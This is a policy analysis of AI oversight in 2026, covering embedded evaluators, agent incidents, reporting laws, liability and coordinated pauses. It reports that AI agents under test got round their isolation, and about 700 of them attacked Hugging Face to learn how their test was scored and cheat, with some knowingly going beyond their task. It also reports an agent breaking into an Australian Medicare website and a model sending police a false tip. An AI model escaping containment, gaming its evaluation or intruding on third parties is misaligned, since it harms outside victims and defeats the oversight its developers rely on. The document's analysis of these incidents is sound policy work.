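In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work at a company with roughly an employee's access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive such access.

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information from METR's reports but can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what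 embedded evaluators could publish.

Other evaluators at Anthropic get less. The company has defined three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators do a narrow task and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
3. They get employee-like access and similar rights to publish. METR is in this tier.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may give it more access afterwards.

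Anthropic compares its arrangement to financial regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority with legal powers over the bank, while Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement.

The four groups that OpenAI agreed to admit in November have narrower access. Apart from Apollo's study of whether models secretly resist their developers, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes these tasks:

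- METR will examine alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's task is useful, but it resembles technical assistance more than an audit. Zvi Mowshowitz thought it seemed a lot like contract work. He cited a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

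Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce scheduled six weeks of work from early December and said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides whether to grant their requests for more information. The evaluators may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about any such model. The public therefore won't see their findings about the period of internal use, which is when the attack on Hugging Face occurred. However, the safety committee of OpenAI's board will get the full report, and Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

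Evaluators also need to talk to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read staff messages on Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other people, that no standards yet existed for this work, and that it expected its relationships with assessors to deepen.

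Employees may hesitate to talk even when they have permission. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed over confidential information believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid that the company would search their phones. Staff who are afraid are likely to disclose less, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

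### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, except for computing costs and workspace. Donors can fund evaluators instead, but there are too few to do so for every AI company.

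Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two already run a joint business group, while a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic said in its announcement that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it might still lose a valuable partner if it wrote a harsh report.

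One solution would be for every developer to pay into a common fund that a regulator would use to hire evaluators, so that companies wouldn't choose who examined them.

### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

Outsiders can learn a lot with good access, as a separate METR project shows. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

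METR could include unreleased models in its calculation, which no outsider with only public data could have done. It also polled and interviewed staff. Users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. This doesn't contradict the lower estimate, because people can work faster on individual tasks without speeding up the whole company. But METR had warned in May that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers, so the benchmark data are probably better evidence.

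In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so readers have to take much of the investigation on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show rivals how to go faster. That is a serious reason to keep the evidence from the public, but it doesn't apply to a trustworthy government institute, which could read the full version and confirm or dispute METR's reading.

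METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI had sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, called it more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

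The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said that from her reading of METR's later findings and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

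METR has no power to make Anthropic act on this. McCandlish promised that the company would publish new safety measures and its own analysis, including where it stands under its policy. Anthropic will therefore decide whether it has crossed its threshold, although METR's work makes it harder to do so quietly.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators should verify or falsify specific safety claims, and warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Specific claims would partly meet Cotra's objection, because everybody could see what an evaluator had checked. A company could also commit to pausing if the evaluator showed that a claim was false.

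### Compulsory checks

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An annual audit could expose broken promises, but it would be too slow to replace testing. Three of the unreleased Anthropic models that METR examined finished training between July and October 2026, so an annual auditor might arrive after the company had used all three and moved on to another.

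Two California bills concern AI auditors and certifiers. SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have given companies a reason to submit to checks, but they might have looked for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Registration alone doesn't make an auditor competent or independent, though the threat of losing it could discourage the worst behaviour. The same problem will arise with the outside auditors that companies promised to appoint under the White House Accord.

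The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with the American system for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency, sets national safety standards, crashes cars carrying dummies into walls and publishes the data. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet the standards, so the agency doesn't approve every model before sale. But it can buy a car, test it and order a recall if the car is unsafe, and the carmaker can't choose a more lenient tester or redact the results.

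Crash testing cars is easier than testing AI models, because engineers understand collisions well and a car can't detect that it is being tested. Still, a government institute could copy part of the crash-testing system without waiting for better science. It could buy access to released AI models as an ordinary customer, so that the developer wouldn't know which requests were tests, and publish the results. It would need the developer's permission or a new legal power to test models that companies use only internally, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

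## Handling incidents and answering for harm

Testing an AI model can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. In 2026, AI agents being tested repeatedly broke into computers belonging to people who had nothing to do with the tests. Each time, somebody had to notice, warn the victim, find out what had gone wrong and bear the cost. The attacks on Hugging Face and on an Australian government website are documented well enough to show who did each of these things and whether any rule required it.

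### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got round both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that other people upload. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some recognised that this was outside their task and joined in anyway.

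| Date | What happened | Who had a duty to act, and under what rule |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI to agents misbehaving in a test, and it let the test continue | OpenAI, under its own security procedures |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Both companies, under the ordinary duty to take reasonable care |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Hugging Face, under privacy law if the attack exposed personal data |
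| 20 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and told Hugging Face | OpenAI also had to tell the European Commission, if the EU's AI Act covers models under test |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports | No AI law obliged OpenAI to invite outsiders |

OpenAI had the best chance to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. One internal team saw agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call traced the 27 June alert to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. A system failure led to a second investigation on 5 July. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber testing two days later. The leaders of that response hadn't realised that the agents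 were communicating, although other staff had seen them do it.

No outside rule specified when OpenAI had to stop the test, so whoever was on call had to use their own judgement. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can end a test. It is also building a system that will end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert quickly. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That may be true, but it's easier to design monitoring that catches an attack after the attack has happened.

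Hugging Face detected the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company didn't know which AI model was responsible. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so it used an open-weight model instead. As in the phishing problem, the safeguards lacked context, but here they hindered the victim.

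The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned that its own agents were the attackers only after a new alert on 19 July, when investigators found stolen passwords and other credentials and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already found and replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI would probably have taken longer to make the connection if Hugging Face hadn't investigated the attack itself.

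OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. It promised to help Hugging Face investigate and gave the company access to models for cyber defence, but didn't mention compensation. The announcement quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that AI safety "won’t be solved by any single company working in secret".

### Who investigates

OpenAI published its summary of the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, on 26 August alongside the full technical report. In the summary, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and blamed it partly on agents' habit of cheating and their persistence when a task was impossible.

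METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own findings the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at a short period around the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read more than a thousand records of agents' work. Their remit excluded the warnings that staff missed in May, OpenAI's response and its plans for preventing another attack. They could therefore explain much more about why the agents attacked than about why OpenAI didn't stop them.

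OpenAI could also remove anything non-public from METR's report. METR said the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. As usual, it took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to enter wouldn't have had to weigh its report against future invitations.

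METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the forum version of METR's report, wanted the law to require such investigations for incidents above some level of severity, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American air crashes.

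The NTSB decides for itself what to investigate in a crash, and the airline can't edit its report. The agency has no power to punish anyone, and American law bars people from using its reports as evidence when they sue for damages. Keeping investigations separate from punishment and lawsuits could be useful for AI too. OpenAI's technical report records that staff saw an alert and let the test continue, which a victim would want to show a court. Without some protection, the next company may write a vaguer report. The protection should cover only the investigators' report, though, because a victim still needs the company's original records to prove a case.

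### The Medicare breach

In June, as part of an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the website, hadn't noticed the intrusion. The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

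| Date | What happened | Who had a duty to act, and under what rule |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent read non-public files | OpenAI had to contain the agent, and Services Australia had to secure the website, both as a matter of ordinary care |
| 11 or 12 August | OpenAI found the breach while reviewing records of old tests | OpenAI should have warned the victim, but Australia had no dedicated AI safety law to set a deadline |
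| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public | Services Australia had to read its own mail |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the flaw, told the country's cyber intelligence agency and took the website offline | Services Australia, under the government's security policies |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach | The minister responsible for Services Australia, as a matter of government procedure |

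OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the breach. It took nearly eight weeks to discover the breach and just over four more to report it. The first delay is easier to excuse, because OpenAI found the incident only by searching billions of agent runs. It attributed the second to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But it could have sent a two-line warning in August and the details later. Services Australia might then have closed the website a month earlier.

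The government was also slow. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency initially rated the breach as low impact. Ministers' staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, and the agency's head of information security said he would ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay. He also said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported that the agent might also have affected three other government bodies.

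A government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime. Australian law prohibits breaking into computers, but criminal law usually asks what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI's staff had asked only for research on medical spending. A prosecutor would have to link the break-in to a human decision, such as running the agent without its normal safeguards. Current law doesn't seem to set a deadline for warnings, and the AI safety law the government plans to introduce in 2027 would be a better way to set one than a prosecution.

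### Mistakes by testers

Evaluators, as well as developers, were at fault in 2026. An outside evaluator misconfigured its tests, and UK AISI's test runs in July led to unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the European technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, listed independent evaluators alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among those that had lost control of agents.

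Whoever runs a test controls what the agents can reach, keeps the records and can switch everything off. An outside evaluator should therefore contain its own tests and report what goes wrong. But the main AI laws place reporting duties on developers, so whether an evaluator must report may depend on its contract with the developer. The developer is also partly responsible if it hands over a model with its safeguards off without asking how the evaluator will contain it.

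UK AISI is part of the government that would normally investigate incidents, but if it investigated its own runs, it would have the same conflict of interest as a company investigating itself. Another public body with enough technical staff could investigate instead. These mistakes are a reason to make testers follow the same containment rules as developers, but not a good reason to leave tests to the developers, whose own tests caused the worst known attack.

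### Duties to report

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its Code of Practice gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

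These deadlines all start when the company learns of the incident, so a developer that never reviews its old test records may never have anything to report. OpenAI deserves credit for reviewing its records, but a rule that punishes late reports without requiring companies to search for incidents would reward them for not looking.

The definitions are narrow too. Most of California's definition concerns incidents in which someone is hurt or killed or a catastrophic risk causes harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify under that part, but the Medicare breach would be harder to fit.

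Even a perfect report to California or Brussels might not have reached Services Australia. Ordinary data breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to report a break-in, but it can't report one it hasn't noticed. Since the developer may be the only party that knows, a law should also require it to tell the victim directly, through a contact channel that someone monitors.

European Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about incidents before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. By November, however, Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a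 questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and which occurred in Europe.

### What regulators have done

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face but before OpenAI found the Medicare breach. It can demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines. *Article 101* of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

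Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's first formal requests for information to 29 August. They covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October and sent more specific questions on 6 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. At that point, the Commission hadn't fined either company, and a spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing their answers.

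The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during a test but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading makes sense as policy, because the victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale, but it is less certain as law because the Act exempts some research and development. OpenAI's case is more complicated because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model meant for customers, took part in the attack alongside an internal prototype.

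The Commission may also have too few people for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating whether AI companies have broken laws against unfair and deceptive practices. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In mid-October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety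 incidents*.

These laws work best when a company misleads its customers, such as by advertising a safeguard that doesn't exist. Hugging Face and Services Australia weren't harmed by anything OpenAI had sold them. The FTC could try to show that poor containment was unfair to consumers whose data was at risk, but it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair practices. It can order the company to change its conduct and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

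The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, wants companies to be liable for harm their products cause and has compared AI to a tool that does what someone tells it. The comparison rightly keeps a company from blaming its software, but it doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody told the agents to carry it out. A closer comparison is probably a dog that escapes from its owner's garden and bites someone, since the owner may be liable for poor fencing even if they never ordered the dog to bite.

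States are acting separately. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over alleged violations of consumer protection law. It also reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide that month. An agent's mistake can waste public money or put an innocent person under suspicion even when no hacking is involved.

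### Making companies pay

A fine goes to the government, so a victim who wants compensation usually has to negotiate or sue. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company more when it expects to pay for more of the harm.

In an invented example, a safeguard would cost an AI company $500 million and reduce the expected harm to the public (the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability) by $1 billion. The safeguard is worth having, because the expected harm it prevents is twice its cost. But a company that cares only about profit compares the cost with the money the safeguard would save it.

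| Share of the harm the company pays for | What the safeguard saves the company | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | Declines, because it would lose $450 million |
| 50% | $500 million | Breaks even, so it could go either way |
| 60% | $600 million | Accepts, because it would gain $100 million |

A company might pay for only 5% of the harm because most victims live abroad, lose too little to make suing worthwhile or can't prove that it was careless. They may not even know whom to sue. Hugging Face couldn't identify the company behind the attack until OpenAI came forward, and Services Australia didn't know it had been attacked. Reporting duties therefore support liability by helping victims find out who harmed them. But because reporting an incident exposes a company to lawsuits, companies will be tempted to stay silent unless the penalty for hiding it is greater than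 the likely damages.

Suppose the law solves all these problems and makes the company liable for 100% of the harm. If the $1 billion in expected harm is a 10% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and the company can pay $10 billion, it will buy the safeguard. But the $1 billion could also be a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. If the company and its insurer can pay only $20 billion between them, the safeguard saves them 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, which is less than its $500 million cost, so the company declines. The company would buy it only if the two could pay more than $50 billion.

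Compulsory insurance would help up to a point. An insurer that might have to pay $20 billion has a reason to inspect developers' safeguards and charge careless companies more. But insurers limit how much they will cover, especially when one event could produce claims from many customers at once. They also have few past AI disasters to base prices on. If they charge every developer the same premium, insurance could even make companies less careful.

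American nuclear power companies share some of the cost of accidents. Each buys private insurance, and after a serious accident at any reactor, they all contribute to a common fund up to a legal limit. A similar fund for AI would make more money available and give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But the public would still have to pay for damage above the limit or go without compensation.

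The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose the safeguard in the invented example would also prevent a 10% chance of a smaller accident causing $100 million in damage. If courts added $3 billion in punitive damages on top of the $100 million, the safeguard would save the company another $310 million on average. Together with the $200 million, that is just enough to make the safeguard worth buying.

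The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of accident Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but revealed a much larger danger. However, $3 billion is 30 times the actual damage in the example, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so legislators might have to authorise larger awards. Courts would also have to estimate how bad the accident could have been, which experts would dispute.

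When nobody can pay for the worst outcome, the government can require the safeguard before anything goes wrong. It would still need some idea of how likely the outcome is, and records of smaller incidents are some of the best evidence for that. In the invented example, the safeguard is worth paying $500 million for if the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%.

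## Slowing or stopping development

When a government requires a safeguard, a company can usually keep developing AI while it builds one. But if models improve faster than anyone can study them, the only remedy may be to slow down, and AI companies say they can't do that alone. A developer can tighten its security on its own, but if it stops training for a year, its competitors can carry on and take its customers and researchers.

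Some companies might race even if they knew their rivals were waiting. Others might gladly wait but not trust their rivals to do the same. The two problems have different remedies, as an example with invented numbers shows.

### Two firms deciding whether to wait

Suppose only two firms, A and B, can build the next generation of AI models. Each can race ahead or wait until it has better safeguards. The tables give each firm's profit in billions of dollars, with A's first.

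In the first example, a firm that races while the other waits captures most of the market.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B waits, A earns $8 billion by racing and $6 billion by waiting. If B races, A earns $3 billion by racing and $1 billion by waiting. Racing therefore earns A $2 billion more whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both race and earn $3 billion each, although each would have earned $6 billion if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

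In the second example, a firm gains less by racing alone, perhaps because a rushed model causes accidents that frighten customers.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 8, 8 | 1, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |

A now does best to wait if B waits, but still does best to race if B races. With these numbers, A should wait only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to wait. Two firms that would both prefer to wait can therefore race because each doubts that the other will wait.

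| Measure | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm can verify whether the other is waiting | Both still race, because A gains by racing even when it knows that B is waiting | Both wait |
| A $1 billion penalty for racing | Both still race | Each waits if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to wait |
| A $3 billion penalty for racing | Both wait | Both wait |
| A shared deadline before which neither may train | Both gain by breaking it | Both keep it if each expects the other to |

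Verification matters in the first example too, because a regulator can punish only the firms it catches. If it catches only half the firms that race, a $3 billion penalty costs a racing firm $1.5 billion on average. That is less than the $2 billion the firm gains by racing, so firms race again.

Firms may also punish each other for racing. Suppose the first table shows monthly profits, and if A races for a month, B will race from then on. By racing, A would gain $2 billion once and then lose $3 billion every month, so it may prefer to keep waiting. But the threat works badly if both firms know when the arrangement will end. Neither can retaliate after the last month, so both will race in that month. That removes the reason to wait in the month before, and so on back to the start.

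The tables leave out the externality: even if both firms were content to race, most of the danger would fall on the public.

### The pauses of 2026

Two AI companies paused in 2026, so the first table does not describe the industry exactly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists the incidents that increased the pressure on them: between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into another organisation's computers. According to Inc. Russia, Altman compared the attack on Hugging Face to science fiction and said no such incident had affected him so strongly before. Anthropic announced its first pauses in a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

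| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | OpenAI | Training of one of the models involved | Unclear | Inc. Russia |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Axios |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| August | Anthropic | Outsiders' cyber tests, and its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the reinforcement learning | Anthropic |
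| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until it was confident that it had better safeguards | Associated Press |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold in November | KTVU and OpenAI |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so the engineers could work on security.

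Most of OpenAI's pauses followed its own failures. A company whose agents might soon attack somebody else has selfish reasons to stop them, since it could face lawsuits, lose customers or provoke a government into intervening. Pausing to fix the problem can be the better choice for the company even if every rival keeps racing. The pauses therefore show that a company can stop despite competition, but not that it would give up its lead to protect strangers.

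Anthropic's next delay is a better test of that. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. In February, Anthropic had dropped its written pledge to pause, so it was not delaying to keep that pledge.

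Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of an American rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead. He said the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, and the same delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. For a short pause, then, the most threatening competitors are other American companies, which are subject to American law.

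The delay may set progress back by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's researchers can improve their methods before the run begins. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. One day's trading doesn't show what caused the rise, but it gives little support to the idea that caution always lowers a company's share price.

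Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsigned and hostile Freedom Bunker article about Amodei's announcement. This shows that a rival kept going while Anthropic waited, but not whether Google would have waited too if it had known, because Anthropic hadn't yet made its delay public.

### What staff and executives asked for

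According to Inc. Russia, 1,178 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on mechanisms that could slow frontier development if necessary. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, so people who disagreed about when to slow down could still sign. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter.

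In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowdown should begin. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones, and compared studying alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, AI was speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face made him fear that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He wrote that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

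He proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In terms of the payoff tables, the evaluators would provide verification. Verification might be enough for companies that would wait if they trusted each other, but companies that would not wait even then would also need to face penalties.

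Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to penalties on 30 November, when he asked for a law based on five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models, and regulators can block those that are too dangerous.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
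4. Developers wait before using a new model to help build a more capable one.
5. Developers may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until their safety measures have improved to match.

Regulators would be able to block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

The fourth principle, the most novel, concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei suggested a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days and compared it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait that exempts safety research.

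A wait matters most when development is fastest. If a new model takes six months to build, adding 14 days lengthens the cycle by about 8%. But however quickly AI can build its own successor, a 14-day wait would limit the process to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a developer could split one large advance into several small ones and claim that none was significant. An evaluator inside the company would be much more likely to notice this than an official who saw only the finished models.

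On the same day, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities, with limits that could rise as safeguards and people improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

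They proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI had begun publishing. Companies could use it to compare models on a common scale, but it might not reflect other kinds of progress. For instance, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so the other evaluations OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity would have to detect that improvement.

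Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they thought common standards would let a developer be careful without falling behind. This is close to the second payoff table, in which firms wait once they can trust each other. But a company that would race anyway might describe itself the same way, because it wants its rivals to wait.

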